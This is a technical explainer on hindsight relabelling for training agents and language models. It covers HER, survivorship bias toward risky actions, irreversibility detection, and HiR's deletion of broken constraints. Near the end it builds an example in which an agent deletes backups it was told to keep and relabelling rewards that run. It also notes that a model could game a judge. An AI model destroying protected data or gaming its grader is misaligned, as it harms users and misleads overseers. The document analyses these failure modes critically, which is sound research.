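# Relabelling failed agent runs as successes: irreversible actions, images and sound, and long tasks

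## How hindsight relabelling works and what makes an action irreversible

Hindsight relabelling is a way to train AI agents on failed attempts. It replaces the instruction the agent failed to carry out with one that the attempt did satisfy, then trains the agent on the relabelled attempt as a success. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

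*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist. Suppose the walker takes a wrong turning and ends up at the dentist's door. The walk fails the instruction "walk to the supermarket" but would be a success for "walk to the dentist", so the route is worth remembering. Suppose the walker also knocked a neighbour's vase off a wall on the way. "Walk to the dentist" still describes the outcome correctly, but it leaves out the vase.

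A trajectory, or run, is the full record of what the agent saw and did in one attempt, and of what it wrote if it is a language model. The agent has the original instruction before it acts. After the run, a relabeller, which may be a simple rule or another model, writes the hindsight instruction. If that instruction only names a state to reach, it is usually called a hindsight goal.

An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule (nowadays a neural network) that maps the current state to an action. A sparse reward is given only when the task succeeds, so an untrained agent's failures all get the same score and provide no basis for favouring one action over another. In goal-conditioned learning, the policy receives the goal as well as the state. One network can then be trained to pursue many goals, and attempts at one goal can provide training data for another.

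### Hindsight Experience Replay

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) is the standard form of the method. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a toy problem. The state is a row of *n* bits, and each action flips one of them. Every episode (one attempt, from start to finish) begins with a random row and a random target row, lasts *n* steps, and gives a reward of −1 at each step where the row differs from the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows. An agent that flips bits at random will in practice never reach the target, so it receives −1 at every step of every episode and cannot tell useful flips from useless ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that more varied exploration does not help, because there are too many rows to search.

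In a four-bit example, the agent starts at 0000 and must reach 1011. It flips the second bit, then the third, the first, and the second again, going through 0100, 0110 and 1110 to 1010. It never reaches the target, so every step earns −1. HER then stores the same four steps a second time with 1010 as the goal. The last step now reaches the goal and earns 0, which gives the agent its first example of success. In the experiment, a standard learning algorithm called a deep Q-network could solve the problem only up to 13 bits, but with the relabelled copies it easily solved up to 50 bits.

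In symbols, each step of the run goes into memory twice:

$$(s_t\|g,\; a_t,\; r_t,\; s_{t+1}\|g) \quad\text{and}\quad (s_t\|g',\; a_t,\; r'_t,\; s_{t+1}\|g'), \qquad r'_t = r(s_t, a_t, g')$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action, $g$ the original goal and $g'$ the hindsight goal. The bars mean that the network receives the state and goal together. Both copies keep the states and action that occurred, and differ only in the goal and the reward.

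Relabelling is legitimate because the goal affects which action the agent chooses but not how the environment responds. The probability of the next state, $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$, does not depend on $g$. Flipping the third bit has the same effect whatever the agent was aiming at. An agent aiming at $g'$ from the start might have acted differently, so HER needs an "off-policy" algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have taken. HER also keeps the copy with the original goal in memory. A method that kept only the relabelled copy would lose the record that the agent failed at its original goal.

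Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. Relabelling worked best when the new goals were states that the run reached soon after the step being relabelled, rather than only the run's final state.

### Three ways to train a language model on runs

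Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt with an example response and raises the probability of each word in that response. For a relabelled run, the prompt is the hindsight instruction and the response is the recorded actions. In its basic form, the procedure does not separate bad steps from good ones within an example, so it makes every action in the run more likely, including harmful ones.

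Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, which uses a simple cross-entropy loss and needs no separate model to predict rewards.

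Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the model attempt the same prompt several times and compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero, and the group contributes no gradient, that is, no direction in which to change the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for pass-or-fail rewards the strength of the update is exactly $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ of the $G$ attempts succeed. With eight attempts that gives 0 for no successes, about 0.33 for one and 0.5 for four.

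Such groups are common. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 attempts per problem. Nearly 45% of the groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that a group with identical rewards gives no reward-driven push even if every response in it is unsafe. If eight runs all deleted the same database and all scored zero, their rewards would not train the model against deletion, although a separate term would still hold the model near a reference copy. *CoRPO* (2025) shows that, with graded rewards, GRPO reinforces a failed run whenever it scores above its group's average.

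Relabelling is appealing because it creates a success in a group of runs that had none. But that success is for a different instruction, so the relabelled run cannot simply be compared with the other runs in its original group.

### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody with access to the system can restore the earlier state without unreasonable effort or expense. This may be because of physical limits, because other people now know something, or simply because there is no copy.

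Some results are physically final. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, built simulated robot tasks in which cloth tears, wire bends too far to be straightened, motors burn out and objects fall off tables. A fall that doesn't break the object is reversible in the sense just given, because a person can pick the object up. Shaik and Venkataraman still count it as irreversible because they ask what the robot can recover by itself, and the robot cannot reach the floor. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, used a similar working test, counting a state as irreversible if a second policy, trained to restore the starting position, has failed to do so after a set number of attempts. They acknowledge that another policy might have succeeded.

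A sent message or a published secret is final in practice, because the sender may be able to delete the stored copy but somebody has already read it. Researchers disagree on how to class these cases. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes an email as irreversible because the software that sent it cannot restore the earlier situation alone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls it "compensable" because a correction can follow, and reserves "irreversible" for things like a settled payment. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in the most severe of its five classes, because a backup cannot undo a disclosure. For training labels, it seems right to treat a sent message as irreversible even if a correction can follow. The correction is a further action that takes its own effort, the run may not contain it, and the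 reader still knows what the first message said.

Deletion is harder to classify, because the same command may or may not be reversible depending on whether anyone made a copy. Even a copy is not always enough. Waghmare and Sufi require three things for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed version. In their tests, restoring a whole file from a snapshot undid the agent's edit, but if a second writer had since changed a different paragraph, the restoration erased that work too, in all four versions of the test file. Text typed into a plain box on a web page came back when they reopened the closed tab in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. These are small tests on hand-picked cases, so they show that such exceptions exist but not how common they are.

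These cases suggest, although nobody in them measured it, that a trajectory often lacks the facts that determine whether an action was irreversible. The record of a deletion can look the same whether or not a backup exists, so a relabeller that reads only the record has to guess whether the deletion could be undone.

Developers also cannot count on rollback, which means restoring an environment to an earlier state so that the agent can try another action. Zhai and colleagues point out that developers can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can only partly restore the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that undo an outside effect, such as a payment, were even rarer.

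### What the method takes for granted

HER assumes that someone can reset the environment, that the trainer knows what the run achieved, that the new instruction captures everything that mattered, and that the result came from the agent's actions rather than luck. The design of its original tasks almost guaranteed all four.

The robot arm's training schedule included at least 160,000 episodes, and the simulator automatically reset the scene for each one. Outside a simulator, as Eysenbach and colleagues observe, a reset often means a person putting everything back by hand, and a robot learning to clean glasses may break them. Shaik and Venkataraman studied what happens without resets, using a simulated arm that moved objects to targets on a table. As the targets came closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended in an unrecoverable state rose from 10% to 95%. The share stayed at zero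 for agents with a reset after every episode. It also stayed at zero for agents without resets when a shelf below the edge kept fallen objects within reach, which rules out the explanation that the task had just become harder. The experiment varied whether mistakes could be reversed, not how runs were labelled, so it bears on relabelling only indirectly. It does suggest that resets can hide the problem, because if the simulator repairs a broken vase before the next episode, the breakage doesn't set back training.

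HER needs a function that takes any state and returns a goal which that state satisfies. This is trivial for the simulated robot tasks, because the simulator stores the object's exact position and the function just reads it off. When Andrychowicz and colleagues moved the pick-and-place policy to a physical arm, a separate network had to estimate the position from camera images, and the arm succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained the policy with random errors of about a centimetre added to its observations, the arm succeeded in 5 of 5. The errors in the camera-based estimates affected the arm's actions but not the training labels, which had all come from the simulator. A relabeller working from the same images could put such errors into the labels.

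In those tasks, a goal specifies only the position of the box or puck. Two runs that leave the box in the same place get the same reward, even if one of them knocked a glass off the table. Relabelling does no extra damage there, because the original goal didn't cover the glass either. But an instruction in words can include constraints on how to do the task or what to leave alone, some stated and others assumed. A hindsight instruction can describe the run accurately and still omit all of them.

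The assumption about luck is the hardest to notice in bit-flipping, because a flip always works there. In general, the next state is drawn at random from those the action could lead to, and a run records only one draw. The argument that the goal has no effect on the environment holds for a goal fixed in advance, but a hindsight goal depends on the result of the draw. If someone runs across a motorway and reaches the dentist unhurt, the record is a perfect example of how to get to the dentist. Relabelling assigns the attempts that failed to other destinations, so the method can lead goal-reaching agents to overrate risky actions.

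## Goal-reaching agents: how relabelling overrates risky actions

Suppose an agent must get through locked doors. It can force the lock, which opens the door 30% of the time and otherwise jams it permanently, or it can fetch the key, which takes longer but always works. In its first 120 attempts, each at a different door, the agent forces the lock 100 times, opening 30 doors and jamming 70. It fetches the key 20 times and opens all 20 doors.

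Suppose we now label every run with the state it reached. The runs labelled "door open" include 30 that forced the lock and 20 that fetched the key. Behavioural cloning, supervised training to copy recorded actions, produces a policy that acts in the same proportions as its data. When the goal is an open door, the cloned policy therefore forces the lock 60% of the time. It opens the door in 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 58% of runs and jams it in the other 42%, although fetching the key would have opened every door.

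Relabelling records the 70 jams as successes at "door jammed". Every label is accurate, but the data for "door open" no longer include any case where forcing the door jammed it.

The cloned policy is still better than the one that collected the data, which opened only 42% of the doors (50 of 120). Developers can therefore repeat the process, using each new policy to collect the next 120 runs:

| Round | Share of attempts that force the lock | Doors jammed | Forcing by the policy trained afterwards |
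|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 70 | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 50 | 31% |
| 3 | 31% | 26 | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 10 | 4% |

Each round multiplies the odds of forcing by 0.3, the chance that forcing works. The bias shrinks, but the agent jams 156 doors over four rounds. Safer-looking actions take longer to disappear. If forcing failed only one time in ten, each round would multiply its odds by 0.9, and its share would take about 35 rounds to fall to 12%. The table's figures also depend on developers throwing away old runs. If they train on the first two batches together, the share of forcing after round two is 43% instead of 31%. Offline training uses a fixed set of recorded runs, so it has only the first round and the share of forcing stays at 60%.

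### Why more data does not help a cloned policy

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied the same problem in policies that learn by cloning to reach a requested outcome, such as a total reward. In their simplest example, the recorded runs use three actions equally often. One action always earns a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the runs that earned 1 took the gamble, so a policy cloned from those runs also gambles a third of the time. Its average reward is −0.17, even with unlimited data.

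They also proved when a cloned policy can reach a goal reliably. It can do so only if the environment behaves the same way in the runs that reached the goal as it does in general:

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\ \text{goal reached})$$

The lock fails this test because forcing it opens the door with probability 0.3 in general, but with probability 1 among the runs labelled "door open". In a deterministic environment the two probabilities are always equal, because repeating the same actions gives the same result. Paster and colleagues point out that most standard benchmarks for offline learning are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem.

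Their remedy, ESPER, groups runs by what the agent did rather than by how lucky it was. One network assigns each run to a group, and a second predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the group. Training penalises the first network whenever the group improves that prediction, because the group must then contain information about luck. ESPER then labels each run with its group's average reward and clones as before. In the lock example, a perfect sorting would put all 100 runs that force the lock in one group, with an average success of 0.3, and the 20 key runs in another, with an average of 1. A policy trained on those labels and given a target of 1 would fetch the key.

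On a scale where 1 is the best achievable average, ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 on the board game Connect Four against a randomised opponent, and 0.81 on the number puzzle 2048. Cloning on each run's own reward scored −0.02, 0.8 and 0.57. So the bias is large in games that involve chance, and averaging removes much of it. But the average comes from many runs, including the unlucky ones, so a relabeller that reads one run at a time cannot compute it.

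### Keeping failed runs under their original goal

HER normally trains a value function instead of cloning. The value function estimates the total future reward from taking an action. HER keeps a copy of each attempt under its original goal, so if all 120 attempts began with the goal "door open", the 70 jams remain in the data as failures.

This reduces the bias without removing it. In HER, each training sample keeps its original goal with probability 1/(*k*+1) and otherwise gets a hindsight goal, where *k* is usually 4 or 8. A forcing that opened the door counts as a success at "door open" under either label. A forcing that jammed the door counts as a failure there only when it keeps its original goal. If *q* is the true chance of success, the apparent chance is

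$$\hat q = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)/(k+1)}$$

For the lock, with *q* = 0.3, this gives 0.68 when *k* = 4 and 0.79 when *k* = 8. An agent that compared only chances of success would still prefer the key, which has a chance of 1. But reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. If the walk to fetch the key reduces the value of a certain success to 0.6, the agent should still fetch the key, since forcing the lock is worth only 0.3. After relabelling with *k* = 4, forcing appears to be worth 0.68, so the agent forces the lock.

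In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) call this survivorship bias and test for it. In a small grid world, a robot could take either a short path past a square with a 75% chance of disabling it or a longer, safe path. HER overestimated the value of the short path, and the robot took it. Q-learning, a standard value-learning method without relabelling, found the safe path. In a simulated driving task, the car trained with HER ran a red light, while the car trained with their corrected method waited.

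In earlier work, Blier and Ollivier ran the test closest to an irreversible action. A robot moves step by step towards a target, but it can also choose to "freeze", which sends it to a random place and holds it there until the episode ends. The robot trained with HER learned to freeze every time. A plausible reason is that relabelling turns the place where the robot froze into its goal, so freezing appears to reach goals very quickly.

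Some researchers had already tried to correct the bias by assuming that the chance of the next state does not depend on the goal. Schramm and colleagues reject that derivation, because the assumption fails for hindsight goals. Leaving out terms for the policy's own goal and the time remaining, they show that

$$f(s' \mid s, a, g) = \frac{f(g \mid s')}{f(g \mid s, a)}\, f(s' \mid s, a)$$

where *g* is the goal used to score the step and *f*(*g* | ·) is the chance that HER will pick it as a hindsight goal. For a forcing that opens the door, the fraction is 1/0.3, which turns the true probability of 0.3 into an apparent probability of 1. For a jam it is zero, so the relabelled data for "door open" contain no jams at all.

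Reweighting cannot bring back cases that are missing from the data. USHER therefore mixes in some goals drawn at random, regardless of what the run achieved, so that jams appear under "door open" again as failures. If α is the fraction of random goals, each sample gets the weight

$$W = \frac{f(g \mid s,a)}{\alpha f(g \mid s,a) + (1-\alpha) f(g \mid s')}$$

With α = 0.5, the mixed data for forcing under the goal "door open" contain 65% openings and 35% jams. The weights are 0.46 for an opening and 2 for a jam. Multiplying each share by its weight gives the true probabilities, 0.65 × 0.46 ≈ 0.3 for an opening and 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 for a jam.

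The correction worked well in simulation. A robot arm that threw a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind, succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. On robot-arm tasks without randomness, the two methods did equally well, so the correction did not slow learning there. On a physical wheeled robot whose short route was sometimes blocked, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and HER reached 4. Ten goals are too few to establish much, but the robot's behaviour differed as the theory predicts. With HER it kept driving into the obstacle, while with USHER it hit the obstacle once and went round.

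In practice, though, USHER applies only part of its correction, because large weights make training erratic. Schramm and colleagues capped the weights and got the best performance with a cap of about 1.3, which would reduce the jam's weight in the example above from 2 to about 1.3. Their proof also assumes that the agent observes everything that affects what happens next. That assumption fails if an agent can't tell whether a backup exists before it deletes a file. USHER still beat HER on the throwing task, however, where the wind was hidden.

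Schramm and colleagues also proved that a version of HER that tracks the policy's goal separately from the scoring goal can learn the right values at the original goal without reweighting. The proof applies only to continuous goals, such as exact positions. With these, a hindsight goal almost never coincides with the original goal, so the original goal keeps its true mix of successes and failures. The proof doesn't cover goals like "door open", because many runs end in exactly the same goal. Even with continuous goals, a neural network may carry over biased estimates from neighbouring goals.

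Some corrections for "hindsight bias" address a problem other than luck. *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) addresses the fact that an agent pursuing the hindsight goal might not have chosen the recorded action. It gives relabelled steps higher rewards than original ones, to push the policy towards the recorded actions. This sped up learning on two simulated tasks, reaching with an arm and flicking a spinner. In the lock example, it would give even more credit to the 30 lucky forcings.

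Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, bias replay in the opposite direction. They replay an action more often if its rewards vary widely, and for such actions they replay the worst results seen so far. The agent then learns as if bad results were more common than they are. They proved that Q-learning still converges if the replay probabilities converge, and their method learned safe policies in two grid worlds. However, the method depends on bad results having low rewards, so a jam stored only as a success at reaching the goal "door jammed" would not be among the worst results.

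### Choosing the task that a run was good at

HER uses a state that the run reached as the new goal. Inverse reinforcement learning asks a more demanding question: for which task would this behaviour have been close to the best possible? Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, derived a relabelling rule from that question. A run τ gets the task ψ with probability

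$$q(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\, \exp\Big(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t, a_t) - \log Z(\psi)\Big)$$

Here $p(\psi)$ is how common the task is, and the sum is the reward the run would have earned on it. $Z(\psi)$ adds up the exponentiated reward of every possible run, weighted by the environment's probabilities, so it is large when reward on that task is easy to get. Without the $Z(\psi)$ term, almost every run would be relabelled with an easy task or one with large rewards. HER's final-state labels are a special case, in which the reward is minus infinity unless the run ends at the goal.

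A small calculation suggests that this rule would still label a jam as a success even if the reward included a penalty for permanent damage. Suppose reaching the goal earns 3, "door open" and "door jammed" are equally common tasks, and the only two actions are forcing the door and fetching the key. For a jammed run, the expression in the large brackets is 0.27 for "door jammed" and −3.29 for "door open", so the rule picks "door jammed" with probability 97%.

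If jamming a door carries a penalty of 10 in every task, the two scores fall to −7.26 and −13.26, and the probability of "door jammed" rises to 99.8%. The run's own penalty appears in both scores, so it cancels when the rule compares them. Only the change in $Z$ affects the comparison, and $Z$ falls for "door jammed" because that task has become harder to do well. With HER's special-case reward, a finite penalty has no effect, because a reward of minus infinity already rules out every other goal.

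If a damage penalty applied only to some tasks, relabelling would tend to assign runs that caused damage to the tasks without the penalty. A run that forces a lock might fail at "open the door and leave the lock intact" but succeed at "open the door by any means".

The penalty does help if the relabeller can also reject runs. With the penalty included, a run that fetched the key scores −0.26 for "door open", while the jammed run's best label scores −7.26. A cut-off at −1 would keep the first run and discard the second. So the penalty has to apply to every task, and the relabeller needs a fixed minimum score as well as a ranking. This follows from the formula, but Eysenbach and colleagues did not propose it as a safety measure.

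Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, offer a simpler approximation. They draw candidate tasks at random, compute the run's reward on each, and pick the task on which it does best compared with earlier runs. A version that needs less computation picks the task on which the run's reward most exceeds the current policy's expected reward. Some of their tasks include energy use and obstacle avoidance in the reward, so the method can distinguish a wasteful success from an efficient one. It needed as little as 20% of the experience that the comparison methods used.

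The same gap appears here. In the lock example, with no penalty for damage, a jammed run does at least as well at "door jammed" as all 120 runs. With a penalty of 10, it does at least as well as only the 70 jammed runs, or 58%. The lower percentage is a useful warning, but the method still returns the best candidate task even when the run was poor at all of them.

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't correct for luck either, at least when it scores whole runs. The environment's probabilities are the same for every task, so they cancel from the relabelling rule. A run that forces the door and a run that opens it with the key earn the same reward, so they get identical scores. Eysenbach and colleagues also give a version for single steps, which uses the action's expected future reward instead of the reward earned. That version can distinguish forcing the door from fetching the key, provided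 its estimate of expected reward isn't already biased by hindsight.

### Learning which actions cannot be undone

A damage cost requires someone to detect the damage. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, designed a method called PAINT that learns to detect it from human labels. A person says whether the robot could still get back from a given state to its usual starting conditions. PAINT then gives every step into an irreversible state a fixed reward slightly below the worst that the task can give. Since the agent stays stuck, the value of such a step is

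$$\frac{R_{\min} - \epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest ordinary reward, ε is the extra penalty and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose each step without success earns −1, with ε = 1 and γ = 0.98. Never opening the door is worth −50 and jamming it is worth −100. Forcing the lock is then worth about 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−100) = −70, so the agent would do nothing rather than force it. The penalty does not depend on the goal, so it could still apply after relabelling, making a jam worth −100 even when the goal is "door jammed". This is an inference from the formula, since the main experiments in PAINT measured resets, labels and task success, not the effects of relabelling. Basic cloning ignores rewards, so developers would instead have to remove the irreversible steps from a cloned policy's data.

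PAINT uses a binary search to avoid labelling every state, which would be slow. If the middle state of a run is reversible, all earlier states are too, and if it is irreversible, all later states are too. A thousand-step run therefore needs about ten labels. The search finds only where a run first became irreversible, so if the run does a second kind of lasting damage, finding it takes another check.

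Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels, and the agent requested a reset when the classifier predicted that it was stuck. In a simulated maze, PAINT used 3,260 labels where earlier safety methods needed 200,000. It needed 80 resets to learn to put a mug in place and 124 to learn to insert a peg. All the tests were in simulation, where correct labels are easy to get. In the maze, the classifier also marked some reversible areas as irreversible. This did no harm because those areas were off the route to the goal, but a relabeller using the same classifier might discard good runs. PAINT also treats a mug on the floor as irreversible, as Shaik and Venkataraman do.

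*There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, uses no human labels and trains a network to put pairs of events from recorded runs in the order they happened. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with two falling objects. A glass is always whole before it is broken, so the order is easy to guess and the fall is probably irreversible. A rubber ball bounces back up, so it is high before it is low about as often as the reverse.

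The estimate can either reduce the reward for actions that seem irreversible or block them. In a task where a cart balances a pole, blocking these actions at a suitable threshold let an agent that acted at random keep the pole up for the full 50,000 steps, while standard trained agents typically managed fewer than 3,000. But a complete block would be wrong for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. Only about 1% of actions in Sokoban are irreversible, yet Ferret estimates that about half the levels need at least one. The agent with a reward penalty solved nearly all the levels, because it could still make an irreversible move when the benefit outweighed the penalty. PAINT, by contrast, assumes that the best policy never has to leave the reversible states.

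The order of events is only a proxy for irreversibility, because it depends on what the recorded agents did. If they often opened a gate and never had a reason to close it, opening the gate would look irreversible. Runs selected for ending with an open door would contain no jams to learn from, so the estimator needs the runs from before any such selection. In PAINT's experiments, an agent using this kind of estimate needed more resets than PAINT did, so even a few thousand human labels seem to add useful information.

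*Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies two further weaknesses. The network compares events only within a fixed stretch of time, so it can miss a long route back, and it uses one threshold for every state and action. The paper replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent gets back within a chosen number of steps, and adds a rollback mechanism and a penalty that applies only past a threshold. The 2026 benchmark by Shaik and Venkataraman is useful for testing such estimates because the experimenter sets how reversible the task is and so knows the right answer in advance.

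## Text instructions: removing the constraints a response broke

An instruction to a language model often combines a task with constraints, such as "Write a critique of this sentence, in two paragraphs, entirely in capital letters." If the model writes two good paragraphs in ordinary lower case, it has failed to follow the instruction. Deleting "entirely in capital letters" from the instruction turns this failure into a success, because the response does everything the shortened instruction asks.

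*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method called Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR). *HIGhER* (2019) had already generated hindsight instructions in words for agents in simple instruction-following tasks. HiR instead uses a rule to delete the constraints the response broke from the original instruction, so it doesn't need to generate a new one.

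The method is useful because full successes are rare when there are many constraints. Zhang and colleagues' training set has about seven constraints per instruction. If a model met each of seven constraints 70% of the time, independently, it would meet all of them in 8% of its responses, and a batch of six responses would contain no success about 60% of the time. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a model without the extra training met every constraint on fewer than 10% of prompts once a prompt had four constraints.

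Developers could instead reward the share of constraints that a response meets. Zhang and colleagues object that this reward is ambiguous. Two responses that each meet four of five constraints get the same score even if they break different ones, so the score doesn't show what the model did wrong.

### How HiR relabels a response

For each instruction, training goes through five steps:

1. The model writes six responses.
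2. A verifier checks each response against each constraint. Code checks "hard" constraints such as length and format. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gives a yes or no on "soft" constraints such as style. A response earns 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.
3. HiR selects two of the failed responses.
4. It deletes the unmet constraints from the instruction and stores each selected response a second time, under the shortened instruction, with a reward of 1.
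5. The model trains on the six original pairs and the two relabelled ones.

HiR selects the two responses with the highest score

$$F(y) = F_{\text{div}}(y) + \lambda F_{\text{int}}(y), \qquad \lambda = 2 \times 1.05^{s}$$

where $F_{\text{int}}$ is the share of constraints that the response meets and *s* is the number of training steps so far. $F_{\text{div}}$ is the response's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about each token (a word or piece of a word), added up over the response.

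The rising weight greatly changes which responses HiR picks. A 300-token response with an average entropy of 0.2 per token gets 60 points for entropy. At the start of training, meeting every constraint adds only 2 points, so HiR mostly picks responses the model was uncertain about. By step 100, λ is about 263 and meeting one more constraint out of five adds 53 points, so HiR favours responses that meet most of their constraints.

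The model wrote the response under the original instruction *q* but trains on it under the shortened instruction *q′*. The importance ratio for each token therefore has a different instruction above and below the line:

$$\rho'_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q', y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the response and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. HiR also clips this ratio, so a token in a relabelled success no longer affects the update if its ratio is above a set limit.

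Zhang and colleagues argue that this procedure teaches two kinds of preference. One is the usual preference for good responses over bad responses to the same instruction. The other compares two instructions for the same response *y*:

$$\alpha_2\, \pi_\theta(y \mid q') - \beta_2\, \pi_\theta(y \mid q), \qquad \alpha_2, \beta_2 > 0$$

Training makes the lower-case critique more likely when the prompt doesn't require capitals and less likely when it does. The two prompts differ only in the deleted constraint, so the model has to base the difference on that constraint. The proof ignores clipping and keeps a probability that the importance-sampling step should have cancelled. But the signs of the two terms follow directly from the rewards, and the rest of this argument depends only on those signs.

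### How well it works

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on about 17,000 instructions and tested them on seven instruction-following benchmarks. They compared HiR with two kinds of reinforcement learning on the same data, one with the all-or-nothing reward and one that rewarded the share of constraints met. They also ran a version of HiR that picked failures at random. On IFBench, a set of 294 prompts with types of constraint chosen to be unfamiliar to models, the models met every constraint in the following percentages of prompts:

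| Model | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Share-of-constraints reward | HiR, random selection | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.9 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The much larger GPT-4.1 scored 39.5. HiR beat both reinforcement-learning baselines in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The only trained baseline to beat HiR was direct preference optimisation, on one benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B.

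The random version, which relabels and replays failures chosen at random, beat the share-of-constraints reward by an average of 1.9 points over the 21 combinations. Using the selection score to choose the failures added another 1.3 points, so relabelling itself contributed more to the gain than choosing the right failures.

DeepSeek-V3.1 judged soft constraints in both training and testing, so a model could have gained points by learning what this judge tends to accept. That can't explain the results on IFBench, where code checks the responses. The reported scores average five evaluations of a trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. On three benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, scores changed by between −2.4 and +2.8 points, so the training did little damage to other abilities.

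*MDP-GRPO* dealt with scarce successes by changing how GRPO computes its updates instead of relabelling instructions. With five constraints per prompt, the modified method met all of them about 20% of the time, against 12% for ordinary GRPO. Those tests used a different set-up from the relabelling tests, so they don't show which approach is better.

### Why deleting a constraint is mostly harmless for text

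A bad paragraph has no effects beyond the text. If the critique comes back in lower case, the reader can discard it and ask again. The training run also leaves no damage, so shortening the instruction can't hide any.

Another reason is that, for most constraints on format, length and style, a user who doesn't mention the constraint doesn't mind whether the response meets it. Somebody who asks for a two-paragraph critique without mentioning capitals is happy with lower case, so the lower-case critique is a good response to the shortened instruction, and a reward of 1 is fair.

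Some constraints on text protect somebody. Suppose the instruction is "summarise this medical record and leave out the patient's name", and the summary includes the name. HiR's rule would change the instruction to "summarise this medical record" and give the summary a reward of 1. The summary harms nobody while it stays in the training system, but a model that learned to include names could later put one in a document that other people read. HiR's division into hard and soft constraints doesn't separate protective constraints from others, because it only determines how to check a constraint, and bans on a patient's name and on the letter "e" are both easy to check by rule.

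*STAIF* (2026), another method for training models on complex instructions, also removes constraints, but it uses the shortened instructions as negative examples, to imitate cases where a constraint has gone missing. The same edit can thus produce a positive or a negative example, and the right label depends on whether the deleted constraint still mattered to the user.

### The same rule applied to backups

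Zhang and colleagues applied HiR only to text and named multimodal and agentic tasks as future work. Other researchers have since applied hindsight instructions to those areas. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relabels the runs of language-model agents, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels robot runs, and *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) relabels routes through visual scenes. *AgentHER* (2026), a method for tool-using agents, prompts its verifier to require evidence for every claim in the new instruction, but not to check whether the instruction omits a constraint that the run broke.

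In a constructed example, an agent is told to "delete the temporary files and do not touch the backups", and it deletes both. The verifier finds that the run broke the constraint about backups. HiR's rule would delete that constraint, leaving "delete the temporary files", and give the run a reward of 1. The model would then train on this run as an example of how to delete temporary files, even though it destroyed the backups.

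The shortened instruction is accurate, since the run did delete the temporary files. But when an instruction leaves out a constraint, we can no longer assume that the user doesn't care about it. Someone who asks an agent to delete temporary files expects it to keep the backups, whether or not they say so.

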